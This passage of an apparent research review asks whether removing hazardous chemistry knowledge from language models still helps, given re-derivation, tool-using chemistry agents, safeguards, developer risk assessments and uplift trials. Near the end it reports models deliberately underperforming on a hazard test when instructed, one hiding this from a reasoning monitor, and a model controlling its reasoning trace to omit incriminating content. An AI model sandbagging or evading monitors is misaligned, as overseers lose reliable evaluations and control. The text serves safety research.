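Like a filtered model, a model that has never read about a molecule has no published route to recall. But GPT-5.5 still had whatever it had learned about similar molecules, and a filter might have removed much of that. The 25 targets were also unusually complex. Difficulty varies so much between molecules that a benchmark average is a poor guide to how a model would do on any particular one.

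### Reading molecules and predicting reactions

To plan a synthesis, a language model must first work out how a molecule's atoms connect, often from a line of text that encodes the structure. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a test of this skill with 816 questions in eight categories. A program generated the questions, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by remembering answers. *MolecularIQ* (2026) examined the written reasoning of several models and found mistakes in reading structures, recognising groups of atoms, following how atoms are arranged in space, and simple counting.

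Some of the routes from *ReTRACE* had errors of this basic kind. Even with planning tools, 497 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 1,250 routes for the difficult molecules failed the audit. Xie and colleagues sorted these failures by the most easily checked error in each. Carbon atoms appeared or vanished without explanation in 23% of them, and the product had the wrong structure in 35%. Another 10% relied on a reagent that could not produce the change shown, and 33% relied on a reaction with no known mechanism.

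The strongest recent models answer nearly all basic questions about molecules correctly. *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) tested 13 models in August, without tools, on 800 questions such as how many rings a molecule has or what it weighs. Claude Opus 5 averaged 95.9% at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.5 averaged 86.9% at its lowest setting and 92.5% at its highest.

The same models did much worse when asked whether a reaction would work. The researchers work at a company that makes molecules to order using automated equipment, and they tested 12 of the models on 640 reactions from its laboratory. Half of the reactions had succeeded and half had failed. The results were unpublished, so no model could have read them. The models received the starting materials, intended product and conditions for each reaction, then predicted whether it had succeeded.

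The researchers trained logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on the company's own data, and it beat every language model on seven of the eight types of reaction. The best language models scored only modestly above chance overall, and most were too optimistic. Letting them reason for longer did not significantly improve their results, and in many cases made them slightly worse. In a second test, each question described two attempts at a reaction that differed only in the catalyst, and the model had to say which had succeeded. No model did significantly better than guessing, although with only 95 pairs the test could have missed a small advantage.

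The statistical method had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on experiments from the same laboratory. But that advantage also suggests that the language models lacked practical details that cannot be worked out from general principles. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko conclude that the models lack the knowledge and intuition needed to reason about these outcomes. If so, longer reasoning may help a model propose a route without helping it judge whether the route will work.

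Other studies also found that models struggle to explain or predict reactions. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for the sequence of changes by which a reaction occurs and for its final product. On research-level problems, Gemini 3.0 Pro, which is no longer among the most capable models, got both right 1.0% of the time and the sequence alone 4.5% of the time. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes leading language models as "far from reliable" at predicting synthesis, but bases this on a 2025 study.

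### From a plan to the laboratory

Few studies of language models test the models' synthesis plans by carrying them out. Xie and colleagues did so for two complex molecules related to cancer medicines. A language model with planning tools proposed the routes, and chemists reviewed them before starting work. The chemists made both molecules, but only after changing both plans.

The first plan needed substantial changes. The chemists protected a group of atoms that would otherwise have reacted at the wrong time, and moved a late step to the beginning because it would have worked poorly on a bulkier molecule. In the second plan, they kept most of the order of the steps but changed some of the starting materials and practical details. The system supplied the main strategy in both cases, so the plans were useful to people who could recognise and correct their faults.

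Even a successful synthesis loses material at every step, and these losses compound just as errors in a plan do. The main sequence for the first molecule had seven steps with yields between 52% and 89%, which multiply to an overall yield of about 6%. The chemists did not try either route as the system first wrote it, so we don't know how far someone following the original plans would have got.

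## Tests of models given tools or outside text

A model that has lost a fact can look it up if it has access to a search engine or database that contains it. It can also pass a molecule to a synthesis planner, which has its own store of reactions, instead of planning the synthesis alone. Tests of such systems show how much protection remains when the model can get the removed facts from other sources.

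### Closed-book and open-book questions

O'Brien and colleagues ran the clearest controlled test, using the biology models they had trained on filtered data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP forget set. Each question had to have a single correct answer that an expert would know without seeing the abstract, and it had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The models took the test both closed-book, answering from their weights alone, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

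The filtered models did poorly on the closed-book test but well on the open-book test, which supplied the abstracts. Their training data had contained little of this material, so they must have taken most of the answers from the abstracts. With an unlearned model, the abstracts might instead have prompted it to recall something still stored in its weights.

The abstract contains the answer, so the model only has to find it, not re-derive it. But a search may also return text that lacks the full answer, leaving the model to infer the rest. Such text could help, as general hints did in the algorithm experiment, but the open-book test did not cover this case.

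O'Brien and colleagues then added circuit breaking, a method applied after training. Like RMU, it changes a model's activations on hazardous text. It turns them until they are at right angles to the original model's activations, so a linear reading that used to extract information from them no longer works. A second loss term keeps the activations for harmless text as they were. The researchers applied this at six layers, from the 5th to the 30th. In a variant, they also disturbed the activations during training in ways meant to bring the unwanted behaviour back, so that the model would learn to resist.

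The filtered models with either version of circuit breaking resisted giving the correct answer even when the abstract contained it. The two methods therefore complement each other, since filtering limits the text a model trains on and circuit breaking impairs its ability to use text about the subject. None of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

Circuit breaking probably has a drawback that this test did not measure. A model that can't make sense of text on a hazardous subject also can't summarise a paper on how to treat its victims. The damage might spread further in chemistry, where hazardous text looks much like ordinary text. The result also doesn't show that circuit breaking would prevent re-derivation. RMU works on a similar principle, and it left many leaks of removed knowledge in the traces of reasoning models.

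### How much the model adds to a search

The models in this test were far weaker than current ones. They had 6.9 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions, and their general training stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions. A current model would probably make better use of a passage. But multiple-choice questions make the task easier, because the model only has to match the passage to one of the options.

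The test's focus on biology also limits how far its result applies to chemistry. A one-paragraph abstract can contain the answer to a factual question but rarely a full synthesis, and published procedures may leave out practical details that chemists take for granted. An open-book chemistry test would have to check whether a model can find several sources, combine them and identify what is missing.

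O'Brien and colleagues object to their own result on the grounds that if a filtered model can find an answer with a search tool, a person could use the same tool and read the source directly, so the model is likely to add little. The test's design supports this objection, because the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The test shows that filtered models can use a passage, but only on questions that a person with the passage could answer without a model.

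The objection is weaker when reading the source is not the hard part. An agent can go through many papers, explain unfamiliar terms and compare sources that disagree, which a non-expert with a search engine might not manage. Experimenters could measure how much this matters by comparing three groups of people: one with only a search tool, one with the search tool and a filtered model, and one with the search tool and an unfiltered model. The difference between the first two groups would show how much a model's general ability helps, and the difference between the last two would show how much filtering still achieves when people can search for the missing text.

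### ChemCrow

A chemistry agent is a language model connected to chemistry software, databases or laboratory equipment. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first, ChemCrow, which gives GPT-4 access to 18 tools. Some search the web and scientific papers or run code. Others work on molecules, for example by turning a name into a structure, calculating a weight or looking up a price. The rest check safety, predict reaction products, plan syntheses, and send procedures to a robotic laboratory run by IBM.

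The agent works in a loop. GPT-4 writes down what the task appears to require, names a tool and provides the input. A program then pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. GPT-4 continues, calling more tools if necessary, until it can answer.

ChemCrow planned and carried out the syntheses of DEET, a common insect repellent, and three known catalysts. When a procedure failed the robotic laboratory's checks, for instance because it used too little solvent, the agent revised it until it passed. Bran and colleagues note that someone with the same tools could probably have obtained the same result by using them individually. This resembles the objection about search tools, except that operating a synthesis planner and a laboratory robot takes more skill than reading an abstract.

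In another demonstration, ChemCrow trained a statistical model on existing data and used it to suggest a new coloured compound that would absorb light most strongly at a wavelength of 369 nanometres. Chemists made the compound and measured its peak absorption at 336 nanometres.

Four expert chemists compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks and generally strongly preferred ChemCrow, especially on the harder tasks. GPT-4 did better only on easy tasks that it could answer almost entirely from memory, such as how to make DEET or paracetamol. The tools therefore helped most with molecules the model knew little about. Tools might also make up for much of what a model loses when knowledge of a synthesis is removed. But the evidence is limited, because ChemCrow's developers chose the tasks and instructed it to rely on its tools rather than its own knowledge.

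### Coscientist

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, an agent whose GPT-4 planner has commands to search the web, run code, look up technical documentation and carry out experiments. A second language model runs the web searches and returns the results to the planner.

In one test comparing search with memory, the researchers asked several models for detailed syntheses of seven everyday compounds and scored the answers from 1 to 5. A score of 5 meant an accurate and very detailed procedure, 3 meant correct chemistry without step-by-step instructions, and anything lower was a failure. With web search, GPT-4 scored 5 in every trial for four of the compounds, including aspirin and paracetamol. It was also the only system to reach 3 for ibuprofen. For two very common compounds, ethyl acetate and benzoic acid,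 it did worse than some models working from memory.

The models' mistakes without search are relevant to re-derivation. To make one compound, a dye ingredient, a model might apply a familiar general reaction, but in practice this would give a mixture containing very little of the intended product. GPT-4 was only occasionally correct when working from memory, but was correct every time with search. In this case, looking up the synthesis worked far better than reasoning from a general rule. However, the models date from 2023, and current ones might do better without search.

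Coscientist also used information that GPT-4 could not have learned in training, such as the documentation for a heating and shaking module released after GPT-4's training data ended. The researchers connected Coscientist to a laboratory robot with this module. They gave it a set of ingredients and asked it to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms. Coscientist looked up the reactions online (about half of the pages it retrieved were from Wikipedia), chose suitable ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The program failed at first because it used a wrong command for the module. Coscientist then consulted the documentation and corrected the program, which ran. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. A chemical analysis showed that both reactions had formed the intended products.

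The manual served the same purpose as the abstracts in the open-book test, but the model also had to find the relevant page and apply it to a practical task. However, the missing knowledge was how to operate a machine, which is what the manual was written to explain.

### Learning from results

An agent connected to a laboratory has another way to fill gaps in its knowledge, which is to try something and see what happens. Boiko and colleagues tested this with two published datasets in which chemists had already measured the yield of every combination of conditions for a reaction. GPT-4 chose a combination, received the recorded yield and chose again, up to 20 times. The researchers scored each choice by its normalised advantage:

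normalised advantage = (yield − average yield) / (highest yield − average yield)

Random choices would score 0 on average, and the best combination would score 1. For example, if the average yield were 40% and the highest 90%, a choice that yielded 80% would score 0.8.

GPT-4's choices improved as it received more results. On the first dataset, starting with ten known yields improved its first guess, but it eventually did just as well without them. With or without the ten yields, it found better conditions than Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for this kind of search. Twenty choices covered 5.2% of the combinations in the first dataset and 6.9% in the second.

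As the previous section described, language models are poor at predicting whether a reaction will work. Feedback from experiments could partly make up for this and supply practical details that they can't recall or deduce. But looking up a recorded yield is much easier than running a reaction. The researchers also could not tell whether GPT-4 had seen these datasets in training, though they argue that its first guesses would have been better if it had.

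### What has changed since

Later agents take on longer tasks. *Speak to a Protein* describes a system called Kosmos that works for hours without supervision, reading thousands of papers and running tens of thousands of lines of analysis code per task. The paper still calls fully autonomous systems of this kind "a grand challenge". *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, a 2024 survey by Ramos, Collison and White, lists collecting information from papers, operating automated laboratories and planning syntheses among the tasks agents perform. It also notes that the field lacks standard benchmarks, which makes it hard to say how much one agent improves on another.

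In some fields, agents still depend heavily on people. According to *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, most studies of language models in catalysis are still demonstrations with narrow tasks, carefully chosen tools and substantial human oversight. *Risks of AI scientists* describes science agents in general as able to select analytical tools, plan procedures and automate routine laboratory work, but unable to match the full range of a human scientist's abilities.

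The language models inside the agents have improved greatly. ChemCrow used separate tools to calculate molecular weights and identify groups of atoms because GPT-4 was unreliable at basic chemistry. The best current models rarely need such help, and the *ReTRACE* results suggest that newer models also use the same planning tools better.

A developer can respond to better tools by limiting which ones a hosted model may use. Fact-level removal doesn't address improvements in the general chemical ability that helps a model use those tools, because it is meant to preserve that ability.

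Adding tools can also affect how a model responds to harmful requests. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested five science agents with four language models on 50 harmful chemistry requests. They found that the agents did not reliably preserve the models' refusals, although some combinations were as safe as the model alone, or safer. Developers therefore need to test the complete agent, including after fact-level removal, because a closed-book test does not show what the model can do with search and planning tools.

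### Safeguards at the tool

Unlike removing facts from the model, a safeguard at the tool can work whether the answer comes from memory, inference or a database, because it checks what a user asks for and what an agent is about to do.

ChemCrow, a language-model agent, has a simple safeguard. When a user asks for a synthesis, it checks the molecule against official lists of chemical weapons and related materials from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international ban, and the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls. The agent stops if it finds a match and gives a warning if the molecule closely resembles one on the lists. Another check flags explosives. Because the lists are outside the language model, removing hazardous facts from the model would not weaken the check against them.

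*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review, recommends that a model be allowed to propose actions but not carry them out on its own authority. The laboratory's system would check the user's identity, restrict the available chemicals and operations, require approval at each stage, and keep a log. It would also have an emergency stop that works independently of the model. The review warns against relying only on one language model to check the safety of another's work.

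*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) also proposes measures for users, including formal training, licences and regular audits of usage logs. *SafeScientist* (2025) gives a research agent separate monitors for prompts, communication between agents and tool use, and a reviewer that checks the finished paper for ethical problems. It also includes a benchmark of 240 risky research tasks in six scientific fields.

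### How well SciGuard worked

He, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents*, measured the effect of SciGuard, a safeguard agent that users must go through to reach scientific software. A language model interprets the request, consults databases of hazards and regulations, and selects which tools to run and how much of their output to pass on. SciGuard also stores earlier requests, so it can detect a harmful pattern across a conversation. Developers can add it without retraining or modifying their existing software.

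He and colleagues tested it on 432 risky requests about chemistry and biology and had a language model score each response for harmlessness. They also used 60 requests designed to overcome a model's safeguards, 70 questions about laws and regulations, and a set of questions about chemical hazards and safe handling. The table shows the results for systems based on GPT-4. The first two columns are harmlessness scores out of 5, and the last two are percentages of correct answers.

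| System | Risky requests | Requests designed to overcome safeguards | Law | Chemical safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 4.89 | 4.33 | 68.6% | 87.5% |
| ChemCrow | 4.92 | 4.88 | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| SciGuard | 5.00 | 5.00 | 84.3% | 90.0% |

The gain on risky requests looks tiny because GPT-4 alone already averaged 4.89 out of 5. Across 432 requests, that average means GPT-4 lost about 48 points in total. The loss could come from about 48 responses that each lost one point or, if the lowest score is 1, from about 12 that failed completely. For chemical weapons, a single complete failure could matter more than many minor lapses.

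SciGuard made its responses safer without giving up scientific knowledge, since it also did better than GPT-4 alone on the questions about law and chemical safety. Access to hazard databases and regulations probably contributed to both results. This suggests that a safeguard may need detailed knowledge of hazards to work well. If developers remove that knowledge from the model that runs the safeguard, they may have to supply it from outside.

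The results also depended on the language model inside SciGuard. With a weaker open-weight model, the harmlessness score for risky requests rose from 4.63 to 4.91, but the score for requests designed to overcome safeguards rose only from 2.85 to 3.43. A safeguard that relies on a language model's judgement has some of that model's weaknesses, which supports the review's advice to include other kinds of checks.

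The perfect scores warrant caution. The team that built SciGuard also wrote the test, and someone who studied the safeguard closely might find failures that a fixed list of requests would miss. Language models are also imperfect judges. In the ChemCrow study, one preferred GPT-4's fluent answers to the more accurate ones chemists favoured. But that study concerned chemical accuracy, which may be harder to judge than harmlessness, and He and colleagues found that human reviewers largely agreed with their automatic scores on a sample of responses.

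### Giving trusted users access

Filtering could also be combined with access controls. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model on filtered data, keep the removed material in a separate database, and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users, such as researchers developing medical countermeasures. A filtered model's ability to use supplied text, which makes filtering look weak, would then be an advantage, because the company could restore the knowledge for one user without retraining the model.

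Circuit breaking would stop the model from using the database properly, which would defeat the purpose of this arrangement. The arrangement also protects only what is in the database. Any user could still ask the model to reason from ordinary chemistry, so the company would also need to screen requests and answers.

### Where the host's control ends

All of these safeguards depend on a host, such as a company that runs the model or a laboratory that accepts orders. The host can verify users, log their requests and close their accounts. It has no such control over software that people run on their own computers.

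Boiko and colleagues briefly studied how Coscientist could be misused and decided not to release its full code, data and prompts until the United States had regulations on AI in science. But they published a simpler version and acknowledged that others could reproduce their results with publicly available software for building agents. Bran and colleagues concluded that ChemCrow did not yet need extensive safeguards because its risks were similar to those of the open-source tools it combined, but said this could change if someone added more dangerous tools.

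An agent running on a private computer may still depend on services run by other companies. IBM operated the robotic laboratory that ChemCrow used, and Emerald Cloud Lab ran some of Coscientist's experiments. Laboratory operators can refuse a procedure whether a person or an agent submits it, and chemical suppliers can check who is ordering a material and why. These controls apply to the physical work, so they remain useful when nobody can monitor the software that produced the plan.

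## What developers' risk assessments show about chemical capability

Most of the removal experiments used small open-weight models. Evidence about the strongest models comes largely from their developers' system cards, which report how the developers tested a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. These tests measure how much a complete model can help people, but do not compare it with a version that lacks the hazardous facts.

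### Thresholds for known and new weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known types of weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new weapons. OpenAI similarly rates a model High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole process without human intervention.

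Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and, in a summary of its tests, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2 (Anthropic, 2026). The CB-1 judgement is a precaution. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is about as capable as earlier models that it had already placed above the threshold to be safe, but does not claim to have shown that the model could help someone make a weapon. The *System Card* (2026) for one of those earlier models, Claude Mythos 5.1, acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model built for speed, counts as a CB-1 model.

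OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports much the same for its strongest released model. OpenAI rates Astra High, again as a precaution, but not Critical. Astra exceeded OpenAI's guideline scores on three of the four tests for High. OpenAI says laboratory studies with people may eventually change the rating.

The judgement on new weapons has become harder. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* placed two versions of an earlier model, released in June 2026, below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Opus 5.5 stayed below the threshold because it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers after relying on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the right expertise missed.

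A model could fall well short of CB-2 and still re-derive a removed fact, because developers would remove facts about weapons people have already made, and re-deriving one of those facts may take far less originality than designing something new. CB-1 is more relevant to the question, but a model could reach it entirely by recalling its training data.

### How much of the testing concerns chemistry

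Both companies put chemical and biological weapons in a single category, and most of their evidence is biological. OpenAI says it prioritizes biology tests because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. Its tests for High cover virology, laboratory protocols and practical know-how, and its new tests for Critical cover proteins, viruses and microbial evolution. Astra's High rating in chemistry is therefore based largely on its biology results.

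Biology scores may be a reasonable guide to general scientific skill, but they are a weak guide to a model's chemistry. A virology test measures little of the skill needed to read a molecular structure or choose a disconnection. A developer could also remove hazardous chemistry knowledge from a model without changing its biology scores.

Anthropic's documents also give more attention to biological risks than to chemical ones. The Claude Opus 4.5 card (Anthropic, 2025) covers chemical risks on a single page and biological risks on more than ten. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 follows the same pattern. Every automated weapons test in the Mythos 5.1 card is biological.

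Chemistry does come into the human testing of Mythos 5.1. Specialists in chemical and biological defence worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios, an exercise known as red teaming, and rated how much it had helped them on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Rating | Help from the model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches |
| 1 | A basic summary of published work, as a junior specialist might give |
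| 2 | Specific information that saves an expert meaningful time |
| 3 | Detailed guidance like that of a knowledgeable specialist |
| 4 | Rare and crucial insights like those of a world-leading expert |

Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third rated it 0. The biology experts gave it a median of 2. Three chemistry ratings are too few to estimate the model's chemical ability. The experts may have chosen scenarios of different difficulty, or the third may have known so much that the model had little to add. A novice might have learned more from the same answers or been misled by them.

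Assessments of chemical risk also depend more than those of biological risk on testing by human experts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that the CB-2 conclusion rests mainly on work by human experts. In biology, Anthropic can also give the next model the same automated tests and compare the scores. The Mythos 5.1 card includes no such series for chemical weapons, so a change in chemical capability would be harder to notice. Anthropic used only automated tests for Haiku 5.5, so it may have little direct evidence about that model's ability with hazardous chemistry.

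Anthropic does test ordinary chemistry, but the card reports the results under the model's general capabilities, not in its assessment of weapons risk. Mythos 5.1 leads on most of the company's life-science benchmarks, including one in organic chemistry that is probably more relevant to re-derivation than any other automated test in the card.

### What the developers disclose about filtering

The cards give little indication of whether either company removed hazardous chemistry from its training data. Anthropic reports using "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" for Mythos 5.1, and uses nearly the same words for Opus 5.5. This description could cover a classifier for weapons material, like the one Chen and colleagues built at the company, or one that removes spam. OpenAI reports that it filters its training data, and the only purpose it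 names is reducing personal information.

Neither company's account of its training data includes a measurement of how filtering affected chemical knowledge. To measure this as Chen and colleagues did, Anthropic would have to train a second model the size of Mythos 5.1 on unfiltered data, at enormous cost.

A strong result in chemistry is hard to interpret without knowing how much hazardous chemistry Anthropic filtered out. If it had filtered thoroughly and experts still found the model as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, that would be evidence that filtering achieves little on its own. The same rating would be unsurprising if it had filtered out nothing.

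### Why the results cannot separate recall from inference

Even if the filtering were fully documented, a useful answer in the red teaming could have several explanations. The experts generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without its safeguards, and it could reason at length, search the web and use research tools. It may have remembered the facts, inferred them or found them on a web page. The expert's questions may also have supplied part of the answer. In a separate exercise, Anthropic's STEM fellows found that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that drew out useful information.

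Comparing a model with its safeguards on and off doesn't help either, because safeguards affect whether the model will answer, while fact-level removal affects which facts it can use to answer. The same experts could instead rate a filtered and an unfiltered model, as in the direct test described earlier, without knowing which was which and with web search turned off.

The errors in the red teaming are somewhat more informative. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 made overly optimistic first plans, made errors of scale of tenfold or more, and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. In those cases, the model had neither recalled the right number nor derived it soundly. Similarly, in the tests on ordinary reactions described earlier, strong models were poor at predicting whether a reaction would work.

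A low score can be misleading too, because a model that refuses a question may know the answer. OpenAI therefore also reports a score that counts every refusal as correct, as an upper limit on what the model could do. On a set of virology questions, Astra scored 55.8% as marked and 63.1% with refusals counted as correct. In tests after fact-level removal, refusal training could likewise make the removal look more thorough than it was.

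A model can also answer wrongly on purpose. OpenAI instructed its models to underperform on 400 WMDP questions, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% although they had lost no knowledge. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read only its written reasoning detected the behaviour on fewer than 11% of the affected questions. The experiment does not show that the models do this without being told to, but it is another reason not to treat a lower score as proof that knowledge is missing.

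An evaluation in OpenAI's card by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, makes it even harder to tell recall from inference. It concerns whether people can monitor Astra's reasoning and does not test chemistry. The institute gave Astra competition mathematics problems to solve without written reasoning, and measured their difficulty in minutes. Astra solved half of the problems at a difficulty of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

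If the result is sound, the strongest models can reason through a substantial number of steps without writing any of them down. Researchers have often treated an immediate correct answer as a sign of memory, but a model like Astra could also have reached it through unwritten reasoning. This may apply less to chemistry because, unlike mathematics problems, chemistry questions usually do not contain everything needed to answer them.

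### From written answers to laboratory results

Each of these tests ends with a written answer, plan or expert rating. A human uplift trial goes further by comparing people who have access to a model with people who do not. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, credited only Anthropic with such a trial as of July 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan on a biological topic but did not have to carry it out. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

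*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether help from a model improves work in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

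The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without. The difference was not statistically significant. The models' usual safety classifiers were switched off, so blocked requests do not explain the result.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to an AI model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a substantial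 one.

Several observations may explain why good answers did not lead to more completed work. When participants had to choose DNA fragments and reagents, the models often suggested the wrong ones. People with models asked for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment better than text does. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which questions to ask or recognise a wrong answer. This matches the red teamers' finding that errors in Mythos 5.1's advice tended to go uncorrected when the user lacked expertise.

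The trial cannot rule out a sizeable effect on the main outcome, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result if models doubled the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial was also easier than real life in some respects, since the laboratory was already equipped and participants did not have to obtain their own materials.

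The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill in using them are improving. A more recent exercise, described in the Mythos 5.1 card, suggests that models may now help more. Five biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imagined crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But every team used the model, so there was no comparison group, and the exercise ended with written plans.

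The trial's figures do not transfer to chemistry because the practical skills differ. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy, which matter little in most chemical synthesis, while a chemist has to control reactions and purify the products. The more general lesson, that a written plan does not replace practical skill, probably does apply to chemistry, since even the expert chemists who made two complex molecules from a model's plans had to change both plans first. If a model re-derived a removed synthesis, the result would be another written plan, and a novice following it would still face the kind of practical work that stopped most of the trial's participants.

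## Whether removing facts is still worthwhile

Sceptics of removal argue that a capable model can rebuild what it has lost. People discovered every known chemical weapon without help from a model, so in principle someone could derive the same knowledge again from general science. A developer could prevent this by weakening the model's chemistry or reasoning, but chemists rely on the same skills, and few would then want the model. Filters also miss fragments of hazardous topics, which may appear in news reports, histories and papers on neighbouring subjects, and combining these may be easier for a model than starting from first principles.

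Defenders of removal accept that a model can reconstruct removed facts, but say that this takes more computation, and more time and skill from the user, than recalling them. They also say that the model has to reason explicitly, which gives a company hosting it a chance to notice. How much these obstacles matter depends on who is using the model, how capable it is, and whether anyone can monitor it.

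### The price of reconstruction

Computation is the weakest of these obstacles. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, Gemma-4-12B recovered Prim's algorithm in 3.1% of trials after unlearning. At that rate, a user would need about 32 attempts on average, which would cost very little with a model of that size.

A model's correct answer is harder to recognize when no program can check it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model proposes ten syntheses of a molecule and only one works. A chemist who can rule out eight on paper has two left to try and will need 1.5 attempts on average. Someone who can't judge them has to try them in random order and will need 5.5. That person may also botch the one that works and wrongly discard it.

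Removing facts therefore hinders novices more than experts. A published procedure that a model recalls correctly has already worked for somebody, while one that it re-derives is untested. Experts can make up for much of that difference, but they could also have planned the synthesis or found it in the literature without the model. So removal most hinders the people who would have gained most from the model's help, which is a point in its favour.

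This advantage would shrink if models learned to judge their own proposals. The tests on unpublished reactions, described earlier, suggest that they are still poor at this, even when they reason for longer. While that is true, a re-derived synthesis helps a novice much less than a recalled one does, but developers can't count on the next generation of models having the same weakness.

### Whether a monitor could catch it

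A company that hosts a model can use a second model to monitor its reasoning traces and stop any that approach a hazardous subject. If the model has to work out a synthesis step by step because the facts were removed, the monitor has more text to check and may recognise the target before the plan is complete. But the company can also screen final answers, and a synthesis is only useful if it appears in one, whether the model recalled it or derived it. Monitoring traces therefore strengthens the case for removal only to the extent that it catches attempts that screening answers would miss.

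Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work. (A chain of thought is another name for a reasoning trace.)

1. The trace exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning.
2. People can read it.
3. It reflects the computation that the model actually performed.
4. The monitor detects harmful behaviour in it.
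5. Reading the trace works better than watching only what the model does.

The defenders' argument mainly concerns the first condition. A model that has lost a fact can't recall it, so it should need to reason. Some researchers go further and argue that a reasoning trace becomes monitorable whenever the model needs it to reach the answer, because the model can't then be inventing reasons for an answer it already had.

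Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found exceptions. They gave four open-weight models difficult prediction tasks, including medical diagnosis, and selected cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without written reasoning. Then they removed one piece of information about a patient, such as age or sex, and measured how often the model still gave that answer. The lowest possible share of the answers that the information influenced is

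minimum influence = (rate with the information − rate without it) / rate with the information

Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis 50% of the time when it knows a patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Then sex must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses, so at least a fifth of their traces should mention its influence. In the actual medical task, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required reasoning, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never mentioned either influence.

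These models needed to reason about the whole case, but could consider the patient's sex without writing about it. In re-deriving a long synthesis, by contrast, most of the reasoning would be about the hazardous subject itself. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become monitorable when a model must spend many consecutive steps on the subject of interest, but they did not test this. They list exceptions, including models with good control over what they write in their traces.

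That exception already matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra controls its reasoning trace better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information. As described earlier, Astra could also hide deliberate underperformance when told to. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages within ordinary-looking traces, and thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although Argon's traces remain legible.

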